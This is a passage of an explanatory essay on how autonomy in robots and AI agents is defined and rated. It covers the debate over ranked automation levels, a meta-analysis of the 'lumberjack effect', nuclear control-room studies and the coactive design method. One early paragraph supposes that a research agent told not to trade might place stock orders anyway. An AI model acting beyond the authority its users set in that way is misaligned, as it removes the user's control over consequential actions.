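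*Toward RAPS* (2024), a paper on measuring people's perceptions of a robot's autonomy, uses five components: the abilities to sense, plan, act, act toward a goal, and do so without external control. Most of these are parts of self-sufficiency, while the last is close to self-directedness. The extra detail helps a designer whose robot senses well but plans badly. It also makes ranking robots even harder, because with more dimensions, one robot is less likely to be at least as good as another on all of them.

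Recent writers on AI agents have also subdivided self-directedness. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates the role that an agent's instructions give it from the authority it actually has. It also distinguishes the maximum authority that a user sets from the authority in effect at a given moment, which depends on safeguards and may be lower. In its example, a research agent can write a valid order to a stockbroker, but the system does not let it place one. If the agent only had an instruction not to trade, it might trade anyway. The 2013 definition of self-directedness leaves unclear whether a machine that ignores an instruction was free to do so, which matters when an agent has access to a brokerage account.

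*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines authority to include what an agent can require other agents to do. An agent that directs 50 delivery robots may be no freer from outside control than one that directs none, but its mistakes will have wider effects.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a rival pair of dimensions. Its "autonomy" is how little human involvement a system requires, and its "agency" is what the system can perceive and affect, given its tools and the data it can access. Agency differs from self-sufficiency, since a program with access to a company's entire payroll has a lot of agency even if it often makes arithmetic errors. The two-dimensional figure from 2013 does not show agency in this sense, so it cannot distinguish an over-trusted agent that might misfile a memo from one that might pay every employee twice. The newer scheme, in turn, does not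 measure how well the agent does its job. It also divides each axis into five levels, so it is evidently compatible with ranking systems by level.

The most direct challenge to the two-dimensional view is that capability may not be part of autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent even when its capabilities and environment are fixed. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* similarly ranks agents by the strongest action they take without a new human decision, and does not count skill at diagnosis. By that standard, the controller in the ranking example clearly has more autonomy than the investigator, and there is no need to weigh the two dimensions against each other.

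*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) takes this approach furthest. It calls an agent autonomous only if nobody retains authority over its behavior. A self-driving car is therefore not autonomous if its owner picks the destination and can override the trip. The definition is clear, but it has odd results. A crude robot that its owners abandoned in a field while it was still running would be autonomous, while the most sophisticated Mars rover would not.

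These writers all accept that capability and freedom are different, which was the main point of the 2013 argument, but they disagree about whether "autonomy" should cover both. Using the word only for freedom lets a single scale avoid the problem of weights, at least when one agent's permissions include all of another's. But a hospital could not use that scale to determine whether its delivery robot can see a patient on crutches.

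## Are ranked levels still useful to designers?

A scale that ranks only a machine's freedom can be perfectly consistent and still not help anyone build a better machine. Bradshaw and colleagues doubted that levels help. The second of their seven myths is that levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for roadmaps. They quoted the Defense Science Board's reasons for abandoning levels and added seven objections, illustrated here with an imaginary hospital robot that delivers medicine:

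| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| Levels treat different kinds of work as equivalent | Finding a route and warning a nurse about a delay both count as tasks for the robot, although only the warning is teamwork |
| Their order is inconsistent | One robot picks its own route but asks before entering a room, while another follows a fixed route but enters freely, and neither is clearly higher |
| Autonomy depends on context | A robot that needs no help at night may need a lot during visiting hours |
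| Levels encourage reductive (overly simple) thinking | Designers picture the nurse and the robot taking turns, when they actually work at the same time |
| Levels neglect teamwork | A level describes how the work is divided, but not how the robot could help nurses with their part |
| Levels are not human-centered | Designers have to remember separately that nurses must be able to understand the robot |
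| Levels give designers too little guidance | "Level 6" does not tell a programmer what to put on the screen |

### The substitution myth

The complaint about different kinds of work is aimed at the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over a person's task and leave everything else as it was. The machine changes the task, but Bradshaw and colleagues think the myth is tempting because an outsider who watches people use a machine sees what looks like the same task done faster. When a household robot takes over a chore, its owner still has to set its goals, monitor it and correct it. Someone who used to mop the kitchen now has to clear the floor, choose a cleaning program and notice the spots the robot missed. This is probably less work in total, but it takes different skills.

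A table in the article, based on a 1997 handbook chapter, compares the benefits people expect from automation with what usually happens. People expect operators to need less knowledge, but operators often have to learn new things, including what to do when the machine behaves unexpectedly. People also expect automation to free up time, but organizations tend to use that time to demand more or faster work. Woods and Erik Hollnagel call this the "law of stretched systems".

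A ranked scale can encourage the myth because each step up seems to move work from the person to the computer. Sheridan and Verplank's scale does show that the person's role changes, since approving a recommendation at level 5 and deciding whether to veto one at level 6 are jobs that don't exist at level 1. But it doesn't show how hard those jobs are. An operator who has thirty seconds to find a flaw in a computer's route may have a harder job than one who planned the route from scratch.

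### Objections to levels and objections to their misuse

Designers can avoid three of the seven problems by using levels carefully. If they rate each function separately, they don't have to treat different kinds of work as equivalent or assume that everything happens in sequence. If they also state the task and conditions, the rating accounts for context. The hospital robot might then have one navigation level at night and another during visiting hours.

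More careful ratings are less general. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, a contribution to a 2018 debate about levels, Jamieson and Skraaning warned that adding more hierarchies and context leads toward a separate description of every situation. Such descriptions may be accurate, but designers want to use levels to predict what will probably happen with a machine that doesn't exist yet.

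The objection about inconsistent order applies to any scale that combines two or more qualities, such as self-sufficiency and self-directedness, however carefully people use it. A scale that measures one narrow thing, such as how many minutes per hour a robot needs an operator, has a consistent order.

The other three objections, about teamwork, human-centeredness and guidance, apply to every ranked scale, because a rank cannot contain that much information. But they undermine a scale only if designers rely on the rank alone. Whether designers still need to know a machine's level depends on whether it predicts anything important, such as how well people will cope when the machine fails.

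### The 2018 exchange

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on models of how people and automation interact. The papers addressed the worry that research methods were lagging behind rapidly developing products such as automated cars, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. David Kaber, then at North Carolina State University, wrote the opening paper, and other researchers responded.

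Kaber, who had published a set of levels with Mica Endsley in 1999, was a sympathetic critic. Kaber accepted that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results and that models based on how one person processes information might not describe operators of complex systems, but wanted to make levels more detailed. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) said each level should include a description of how people respond to it, both in normal conditions and when something goes wrong. As an example, Kaber added likely effects on drivers to the levels of driving automation published by SAE, the engineering standards organization.

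Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber argued for keeping levels for now because they are convenient and human factors researchers have nothing better to offer. Convenience is a stronger reason than it sounds, because a machine with four functions, each of which could be at any of ten levels, has 10,000 possible designs. A team starting out cannot build or simulate them all, and a few ranked options at least give it somewhere to begin.

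In the commentary *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design*, Endsley, of SA Technologies, agreed that designers need a broader model that also covers the machine's interface and the ways people interact with it, but kept the level as one of the variables. The reason is clearer in Endsley's 2018 slides, *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, which describe an "automation conundrum". The more capable and reliable automation becomes, the less likely its operators are to notice a problem in time to take over. If so, how much the machine does by itself has real consequences, and designers have to choose it whether or not they call it a level.

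Christopher Wickens helped develop the model that gives a machine separate levels for four stages of work. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), he argued that two changes to the model could address some of Kaber's concerns. One simplifies it by combining stages and levels into a single "degree of automation". The other elaborates it to allow for points where a small increase in automation abruptly changes people's responses.

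Christopher Miller took a middle position. In an earlier report, *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, he had described a level as a label for a range of fairly similar relationships between people and automation. By Kaber's account, Miller argued in 2018 that these labels can help researchers find which features of automation affect human performance, but leave out details that designers need. Miller wanted more attention to how people and machines negotiate who will do what, which requires some shared understanding of the task.

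Matthew Johnson and colleagues proposed that designers decide what to automate by studying how people and machines depend on one another, instead of starting from ranked levels. Neelam Naikar made the related point that levels describe who does what in a system but not who could do it. This matters when an operator is busy and somebody else has to step in. Missy Cummings saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems.

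Jamieson and Skraaning, the critics most hostile to levels, answered Kaber's second reason by arguing that researchers should be willing to reject a model that predicts badly even if they have no replacement. Their argument is right if levels mislead designers, but less convincing if levels are only vague, since a vague guide can be better than none. They also doubted that finer detail would help, because they suspected the concept itself was faulty.

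Critics of autonomy levels drew partly on the experience of people who had tried to use them. A 2013 report for the Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had given their pilots a simple hierarchy of automation levels and later dropped it. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations, which do not form a single order. The airlines told pilots to use whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a software architect from Schlumberger asked whether anyone was finding levels useful, and nobody said yes. One audience's silence is weak evidence, but the airlines' experience confirms that a single ranking can fail in practice.

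Jamieson and Skraaning also listed questions from their own work on highly automated nuclear plants that research on levels had not helped them answer. They asked whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that represents them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. These unanswered questions support the complaint about guidance. But Jamieson and Skraaning warned that focusing on teamwork or trust alone could narrow designers' thinking just as levels had.

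In 2019 Kaber suggested a compromise: designers would start with levels to identify possible divisions of work, then use Johnson's approach and others for detailed design and prototype testing. This accommodates the complaint that levels lack detail, since early concepts don't need much. But a team might settle on a division of work in the first month and use the later methods only to refine it.

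### The evidence from 18 experiments

The best evidence that levels predict something important is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey. They combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the versions from least to most automated and compared this ranking with how well people performed.

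They expected more automation to help while it worked and to hurt when it failed. They called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They measured the relationship with Kendall's tau, a correlation for rankings that runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that the two rankings match exactly, −1 means that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means that they are unrelated. These are the averages:

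| Measure | Experiments | Correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |

People with more automation tended to perform better in routine conditions and report a lower workload. They also knew less about what was happening and did worse when they had to take over.

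Most of these results are weaker than the routine benefit. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. The team also tested only for effects in the direction it predicted. If it had tested for effects in either direction, the results for failure performance and situation awareness would also have missed the usual 5% threshold.

The team then looked at six experiments in which the automation moved from analyzing information to choosing an action, as when medical software goes from suggesting a diagnosis to recommending a treatment. In these experiments, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, which is extremely strong. The team concluded that if operators may have to take over, they should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. It also questioned the common advice that medium levels are best, because each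 increase in automation seemed to add some risk.

This is the kind of guidance that Bradshaw and colleagues said levels could not give. But only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Manzey coauthored both, so the finding is a reasonable warning for designers but not an established rule.

The meta-analysis also avoided the problem of inconsistent order. The team counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level at the same stage, the same level at a later stage, or a higher level at a later stage. This rule could not rank a system that fully automates the analysis against one that slightly automates the decision, and none of the 18 experiments included such a comparison. The results therefore support ranked levels where the ranking is obvious, but do not cover the cases that the critics found most troubling.

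### Nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning objected that the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. In the other four, the pattern largely disappeared. More automation improved routine performance in one experiment, made no difference in two and worsened it in the fourth. Situation awareness did not change in any of the three that measured it. However, only one of the four measured performance after a breakdown, so these experiments provide very little evidence about whether professionals suffer from the lumberjack effect.

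To fill this gap, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) revisits four older studies in nuclear control-room simulators, most of them at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway.

In a 2009 study, automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power, and operators helped when systems failed. The researchers expected the operators to lose track of events because they had never worked with automation that controlled the whole plant. They searched the performance data for signs of this and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined each case, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected problems were absent.

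The 1998 study is a bigger problem for levels, because it suggests that people may not be able to assign them. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the sorting by counting how many automatic devices were active, how long they ran and how often operators did the work by hand. Depending on the formula, almost any classification was possible. They concluded that levels might be an abstraction with no basis in real work. The result could also mean that the plant had many forms of automation, each with its own level, and that no formula could sensibly combine them.

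The other two studies, both from 2002, tested software that guides operators through written procedures. In the first, at a French simulator, people did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures. Automation had no effect on workload, situation awareness or how well people handled failures. But judging from the statistics, there were probably only about six participants, who worked alone and did not have to use the software. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides describe the participants as mostly engineers at one point and as licensed operators at another.

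The second experiment used licensed crews in Norway and compared manual procedures with three degrees of automation. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) appears to be the full report of this experiment. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The researchers did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance during failures. They advised designers to be careful about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

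### Why the results disagree

Wickens, Onnasch, Manzey and Angelina Sebok replied in the same issue of *Human Factors* with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They admitted that their meta-analysis had too few studies of real operators, but argued that the control-room experiment had not tested their prediction because its automation never failed. Instead, the plant failed, for example when a valve did not close, while the procedure software kept working. More automation might well help in that situation.

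The objection is a good one, and Jamieson and Skraaning's tables lend it some support. In 2018 they listed the experiment's result as task performance under routine conditions and left the column for performance after a breakdown empty. In 2020 they described the same result as failure performance. Either label is defensible, since the plant had failed but the software had not. However, only a software failure would test what happens when operators lose the software's help.

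The two sides also measured situation awareness differently. The control-room crews rated the importance of different plant measurements. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know a valve matters without knowing whether it is open or closed. A well-trained crew could do well on this questionnaire using general knowledge of the plant, so the rise in awareness is weaker evidence against the lumberjack effect than it seems.

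The crews themselves, however, reported more trouble staying in the loop when the procedures were more automated. Wickens and colleagues complained that Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight because performance had not changed. Ratings can be wrong, but the slides show that this result was statistically clearer than the rise in situation awareness, which only just reached significance. A designer who saw both results would have some reason to worry about the more automated version.

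There were also too few crews to distinguish a small effect from no effect. Wickens and colleagues counted eight in each condition and noted that a moderate effect could easily go undetected. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that null results are still evidence, and suspected that any lumberjack effect outside the laboratory is too small to matter.

The results of even a perfect experiment might not hold in a control room, because the people and the work are different. A student who has practiced for a few hours usually sees automation fail at random and has little chance to learn when to distrust it. An experienced operator may know that a certain sensor is unreliable during start-up, and can watch it more closely or ask a colleague to. Operators also manage their workload by putting off less urgent tasks. More automation could therefore harm novices' performance on simple tasks while experts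 compensate for it.

However, experts may not always be able to compensate. Participants in these experiments typically see several failures in one session, and people are usually worse at catching the first failure than later ones. Real automation may work for months before it fails, so experiments of both kinds could underestimate the danger. In a fair test, licensed crews would use the procedure software for a long time before it was switched off without warning in the middle of a task. Researchers would then compare the crews' performance before and after the shutoff at each degree of automation. As of 2026 no one seems to have published such a test, and the question still appears to be open, as Wickens and colleagues concluded in 2020.

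Since then, part of the argument has moved from levels to what counts as a failure. Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification of automation failures that separates a broken component from a wider failure in which the automation works as designed but receives bad information. In the 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, for instance, a faulty altimeter led the automatic throttle to cut power during the approach. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) pointed out that this classification sorts failures by their visible symptoms, and proposed a complementary one based on how people and automation interact. These distinctions could help researchers design better tests of the lumberjack effect. They also suggest that designers need to know how a machine is likely to fail, which they can't learn from its level of autonomy.

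Research on cars shows a similar problem. Partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, is a single level on SAE's scale. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, noted that in some studies it left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while in others their workload was about the same as in manual driving. Results were also mixed on whether drivers looked away from the road much more often. Differences in method may explain some of this, but a carmaker who knows only that a car is partially automated cannot yet predict its driver's mental workload.

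## How does coactive design work?

Coactive design is a method for designing machines around the ways they and people depend on one another. Matthew Johnson and colleagues had been developing it since about 2010 when they urged designers in 2018 to start from this interdependence. *The fundamental principle of coactive design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) makes the method's central claim that interdependence must shape autonomy. This means a designer should first work out how the people and machines on a team will rely on one another, and only then decide what each machine does by itself.

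An engineer designing the hospital robot that delivers medicine could start from autonomy, listing what the robot could do alone, building as much of that as possible and leaving the rest to the nurses. If the engineer started from interdependence instead, they might notice that the robot cannot always tell a blocked corridor from a crowded one, but any nurse could at a glance. The robot would then need to be able to stop, show a nurse the corridor and act on the nurse's answer. This ability changes the navigation software and would be hard to add later to a robot that plans and drives without pausing.

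Coactive design borrows the idea of joint activity from the linguist Herbert Clark, who contrasted playing a solo with playing a duet. A musician in a duet has to play the notes and also listen to the other player and keep time with them. Similarly, a robot on a team has to meet requirements that come from the teamwork as well as those of the task.

### Required and opportunistic interdependence

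*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) sets out the method in full. It begins with capacity, which is the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a person or machine needs to do a job competently alone. A robot that fetches a soda has to find the refrigerator, open it, pick up the right can and have enough battery charge for the trip. If it lacks any of these capacities, it is dependent. Dependence can vary with context, since a slow robot may manage well unless its owner wants the soda within 30 seconds.

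In coactive design, interdependence means the relationships that people and machines use to manage dependencies when they work together. Some are required (or "hard"), because the work cannot go ahead without them. For example, a robot that can lift at most 50 pounds needs a partner for anything heavier. Others are opportunistic (or "soft"), because they improve the work but aren't necessary for it. A robot that usually recognizes a coffee mug could fetch one alone, but it would make fewer mistakes if a person confirmed its choice.

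Most of the article's examples of opportunistic help come from ordinary life, such as telling a colleague that you are running late or that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suggest that skill at this kind of help often separates great teams from good ones, but they offer no data. Designers are also likely to overlook such help, because traditional function allocation doesn't prompt them to ask whether a person could still be useful once they have established that the robot can fetch the mug.

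Help can also create new dependencies. A blind person may need a guide dog to get around, and then need a way to tell the dog where to go. Designers therefore have to ask what each form of help requires, and they may have to repeat the question several times before they find no new dependencies.

### Observability, predictability and directability

To support a relationship, designers have to meet three kinds of requirements. Observability means that team members can see and interpret the relevant parts of one another's status and knowledge of the task and surroundings. Predictability means that each member's actions are regular enough for the others to rely on when planning their own. Directability means that members can influence one another's behavior by giving orders, making suggestions or warning of problems. All three apply in both directions, so a robot may also need to observe, predict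 and direct a person.

*A Fast, Autonomous, Bipedal Walking Behavior over Rapid Regions* describes a two-legged robot whose designers used these requirements. *A Fast, Autonomous, Bipedal Walking Behavior over Rapid Regions* (2022) has an operator choose a destination, after which the robot plans a path for its body and then plans each footstep. For this one action, the requirements look roughly like this:

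| Requirement | What the software has to do | What the interface has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Turn laser scans into a height map of the ground | Display the map and the robot's position |
| Predictability | Finish each plan before acting on it | Preview the path and the footsteps |
| Directability | Wait for a decision, and plan again after a rejection | Let the operator set the destination and approve or reject each plan |

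The robot does nearly all the planning, but the operator can affect the result at two points. Leaving out any one requirement would make the others much less useful. An operator who could see the ground but not the planned footsteps would have no reason to reject them, and one who could see a bad footstep but not reject it could not prevent a fall. During development, these checkpoints also helped the engineers catch failures early. Later, the engineers could let the robot replan continuously, with the operator still able to step in.

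Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little, and advise designers to aim for enough observability, predictability and directability to support the relationships they have chosen. This advice is sensible but leaves open how much is enough. The survey *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019) listed this as an unanswered research question, since the right amount may differ between tasks.

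### Filling in the table

Designers use a procedure called interdependence analysis to find the relationships and record the analysis in a table. They start with a conventional task analysis, breaking the job into tasks and subtasks. Next to each subtask, they list the capacities it needs, such as sensing, recognizing, deciding about or moving an object.

The designers then list the ways the team could divide the roles. In each arrangement, one member is the performer and the others are possible supporters. A team of one robot and one operator has two arrangements, because either can perform while the other supports. For every capacity, the designers color each cell according to this key:

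| Color | In the performer's column | In a supporter's column |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Help could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Help could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Can contribute, but not enough | Help is required |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

The combinations matter more than the individual colors. An orange performer next to an orange supporter marks a required relationship, like the robot that needs a partner to lift a heavy box. A yellow performer next to a yellow supporter marks an opportunity to prevent mistakes. A yellow performer next to a red supporter signals a risk, because the performer will sometimes fail and nobody can step in. Even a green performer may have a green supporter, as when a person can find a route but a computer can find the shortest one much faster.

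Finally, the designers choose which arrangements to support. For each, they work out who needs to observe what, who needs to predict what, and how the members need to direct one another. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot from T. W. Fong's 2001 thesis. The robot could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether one was passable, while a person could often tell from a picture. So the person had to be able to see the obstacle, the robot had to ask before going on, and the answer had to change what the robot did. Fong met all three requirements with a handheld computer that showed a photograph and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself, so the help was opportunistic.

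Designers have to choose how to meet the requirements in the table. A live video or a map might have met the same requirements as the photograph, and Johnson and colleagues accept that choosing between such solutions will probably remain "more of an art than a science." After building a solution, designers have to check whether it has disturbed any other relationship, and revise the table if it has. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a thesis that still uses the method, describes this cycle as the method's basic structure and finding the relationships as its most complex part.

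### Picking up a hose

The longest worked example comes from DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 contest in which teams operated a simulated humanoid robot in a simulated disaster. In one task the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. The operator saw only what the interface displayed, and the organizers delayed all communication by at least half a second. Johnson and colleagues competed as part of the IHMC team and published their table for picking up the hose. These are four of the capacities they discuss:

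| Capacity | Robot | Operator | The team's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out footsteps | Has to do it | Can hardly help, because of the delay | Work hard on the walking software |
| Recognizing the hose | Cannot do it | Can do it easily | Leave it to the operator |
| Positioning the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | Let either do it, with help from the other |
| Verifying the grasp | Cannot do it | Can do it with a good view | Give the operator a better view |

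The team could have spent months on software to recognize the hose, but it expected that such software would never be as reliable as a person, so it left recognition to the operator. Because the robot still had to walk up to the hose and reach for it, the operator needed a way to tell it where the hose was.

The team's answer was a virtual hose that the operator could drag onto the real one in a three-dimensional model of the scene. The robot used the virtual hose's position to plan where to step. As the robot moved, small errors built up in its estimate of its own location, and the virtual hose drifted away from the real one. This drift made the error observable to the operator, who could correct it by dragging the virtual hose back.

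To position the robot's hand, the operator moved a virtual arm instead of controlling each joint. The arm turned from green to red when the robot could not reach the chosen position. The robot helped the operator here by calculating its joint limits, which the operator could not easily picture. The team also marked the part of the hand that could grip, so the operator could rotate the hand around the hose and approach it from another side.

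Verifying the grasp was difficult because the hand hid the hose from the robot's camera. The team added a view of the model that the operator could rotate to any angle.

The ratings describe only one moment in the project. The operator could not see the hose until the team had built a basic video display, so an earlier table would have rated the operator as unable to recognize the hose. The team had to keep updating the table as it built the system.

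### What a level would have recorded

The same team also tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose, and its attempts show what a single level of autonomy would not have captured. In the first version, the robot played back recorded movements from a successful attempt. This failed repeatedly. The robot could not verify its grasp, and the recording gave the operator no opportunity to do so.

In the second version, the robot played the recording one step at a time and displayed the next movement before making it. The operator could spot a bad grasp, but then had to abandon the sequence and record a new one. The third version, which worked well enough for the contest, also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

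On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the first version is at level 7 or higher, since the robot acts without asking. The second and third are both at about level 5, assuming the robot waits for approval before each step. So the version with the highest level was the least useful, and the other two have the same level even though the team rejected one and kept the other. Those two differ in what the operator can do after noticing a problem, but level 5 covers only whether the robot needs approval.

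Rating each function separately, as in the four-stage model from 2000, would record that the operator recognized the hose while the robot handled its own footsteps. It would not record that the robot needed the hose's position or that the operator needed to see behind the robot's hand, and a programmer would have to build support for both needs.

The example is less persuasive as proof that the table prevents mistakes. Johnson and colleagues write that the table indicated what could go wrong with the recording, but the team tried it anyway and gave it up only after many failures. They also concede that a creative designer could have invented the virtual hose and arm without coactive design. They reply that the method is repeatable and gives designers criteria for judging a solution. That is a reasonable defense, but evidence is needed to show whether the method leads other teams to better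 robots.

### How reliable are the ratings?

The colors depend heavily on judgment and are less precise than they look. Yellow covers every degree of reliability from just below perfect to fairly poor, so two robots can have the same column of yellow cells but very different chances of completing a job. If the job has ten independent steps, a robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will complete it about 90% of the time, while one that succeeds at each step 60% of the time will complete it less than 1% of the time.

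Analysts can also disagree about what they are rating. In *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) had two firefighters and three researchers use an extended table to plan how a robot and a firefighter could search a burning building. The participants had trouble deciding what counted as performing a task. If a firefighter drives the robot by remote control, the two might be doing the job together, or one might be supporting the other. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest splitting the task further, into deciding where to go and physically moving, since only the robot can do the second. The group finished the table, and one participant was pleased that they had all agreed on the result. The test was very small and used a modified table, but the difficulty of assigning roles would affect the original too.

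The colors cause some confusion because orange means "not quite capable" in one column and "indispensable" in another. Their meaning has also changed. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) analyzes how a robot opens a door, using a diagram with arrows that show which parts depend on which. In this diagram, orange marks a part that works too poorly for the parts that rely on it, and red marks a function that is missing or never works. The diagram is good for finding weak points, but a reader who knew only the 2014 key could misread it. *Coactive Design in Systems Engineering* (Tai, 2021), a thesis on search and rescue, recommended looking for categories that do not depend on color.

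The color key has no color for permission or for a supporter who gets in the way, such as an operator who keeps interrupting a robot that was doing fine. Johnson and colleagues recognize that rules and authority create relationships between team members, but their colors rate only capacity, which is close to self-sufficiency. Centeio Jorge and colleagues added columns for whether team members are willing to do a task and whether outside circumstances allow it. In their example of making french fries, a kitchen robot is not allowed to hold a knife, so it cannot chop the potatoes however skilled it is. This criticism comes partly from inside the original group, since one of the three, Catholijn Jonker, also coauthored the 2014 article.

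The ratings also treat a person's ability to help as fairly constant. An operator who can verify a grasp today may stop checking carefully after the robot has got it right a hundred times. Experiments on the lumberjack effect suggest that this is a danger, at least for novices. A designer could lower the operator's rating to allow for it, but would need evidence from outside the table to decide how far.

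Work that lasts days or weeks creates another difficulty. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) adopts the three requirements for AI agents but raises the question of how people and agents can keep relying on stored information as a project changes. An agent's notes from Monday might still be visible on Friday but out of date. The operator and robot in the hose task did not face this problem because they were working on the same thing at the same time.

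### Tables that grow

The table also takes more work to fill in as the team grows. If every member can be the performer and all the others can be supporters, a team of *n* members needs *n* arrangements with *n* cells each, or *n*² cells for every capacity. That is 4 cells for a robot and its operator, and 100 for a team of ten. With 200 capacities, the team of ten would need 20,000 ratings, which approaches the work of a full ALFUS evaluation.

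Zach (2016) ran into this problem in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design*, a thesis on a planned Marine Corps system. The Marines wanted several people to work with several drones and ground robots on scouting missions. Zach simplified the team to one person, one drone and one ground robot, but still had nine cells per capacity. Each of the six steps Marines follow in planning and leading a mission had its own table, and the tables were so large that the thesis prints them in 24 pieces.

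One remedy was a fifth color, gray, for cells that do not apply. For example, only the drone can keep clear of other aircraft, and the ground robot cannot help it. Graying out the impossible combinations removed seven of the nine cells, leaving the drone as performer and the Marine as possible supporter. Johnson and colleagues also suggest letting a column stand for a role or category instead of an individual. Ten identical drones could then share a column, as long as they are interchangeable.

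Adding detail has a similar drawback. The first version of the table by Centeio Jorge and colleagues needed 24 entries per task for just one person and one machine, and people found it overwhelming. The researchers cut this to nine and replaced the colors with checks and crosses. Two participants then wanted more choices than yes or no, and three complained that the answers depended on the context, so people might have to fill in the table again when the context changed. One said the table was unsuitable for situations that change rapidly.

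Johnson and colleagues do not directly address how to control the overhead of working together, such as the time an operator spends answering a robot's questions. They say the analysis at least helps designers direct their effort where it is most likely to be useful. In the contest, they knowingly accepted a penalty for sending more data between operator and robot because they thought the operator's help was worth it.

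### No score for buyers

Interdependence analysis produces a list of relationships and requirements, not an overall score. A hospital could not reliably choose between two delivery robots by counting the green cells in their tables, because a manufacturer could raise the count by splitting "open the door" into "turn the handle" and "push the door." A regulator who wanted to ban delivery robots above a certain degree of independence would also have no number to use as the limit.

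Buyers and regulators could use the individual requirements instead. A hospital could require that nurses be able to see where the robot is going and redirect it, then test both robots against that requirement. The requirements have to be specific enough to test. Tai recommended adding the required specifications to the table alongside the capacities. "Lift a hose" could then become "lift a 20-pound hose to waist height."

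Coactive design doesn't give designers a rule for choosing among workable arrangements. The firefighters and researchers who tried the extended table asked about the consequences of assigning a task to the person or the machine, and how to decide. Centeio Jorge and colleagues had considered including workload and completion time, but learned from their earlier interviews that these figures would be very hard to get. Without them, the table can show that either a nurse or a robot could carry the medicine, but it doesn't help designers choose between them.

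*A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024), a survey, objects that coactive design does not consider robustness or security. The robustness objection seems unfair, since the main reason for supporting several arrangements is to have another ready when the first fails. The security objection is stronger, because an attacker might use any channel that lets an operator redirect a robot, and nothing in the table prompts designers to ask who else could send the command. The Marine Corps project relied on a separate thesis for its threat analysis.

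### A replacement for levels?

It is debatable whether coactive design is an alternative to function allocation or a better version of it. The table starts with a conventional list of tasks, and its performer columns record who could do each one. Centeio Jorge and colleagues treat it largely as an aid to dividing work. Johnson and colleagues themselves write that the arrangements can be thought of as the options in adjustable autonomy.

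They argue, however, that assigning tasks cannot account for joint work because it leaves out how the people and machines assigned those tasks coordinate. They use the supporter columns to address this. Traditional function allocation ends once a designer has assigned each task. In coactive design, the designer also asks how other team members could help, and may keep two or three arrangements available so that the team can switch between them. Coactive design is thus function allocation with a large and useful addition, though its inventors might see it as a bigger departure.

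The method replaces autonomy levels as a source of requirements, but designers can use both. Johnson taught Zach the method in person, and Zach's thesis repeats the argument that designers should focus on interdependence instead of autonomy. Yet the first task in Zach's first table is to set the system's desired level of autonomy. Zach borrowed an eight-level scale from work on spacecraft and expected the system to begin a mission at one level and adjust as the situation changed. A Marine would choose the level from a menu.

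## What evidence supports coactive design?

Most of the evidence for coactive design comes from the people who invented it. In 2012 they ran a laboratory experiment to test the reasoning behind the method, and their institute competed in a series of contests from 2013 to 2015 with robots designed using it.

### Searching for blocks with a silent partner

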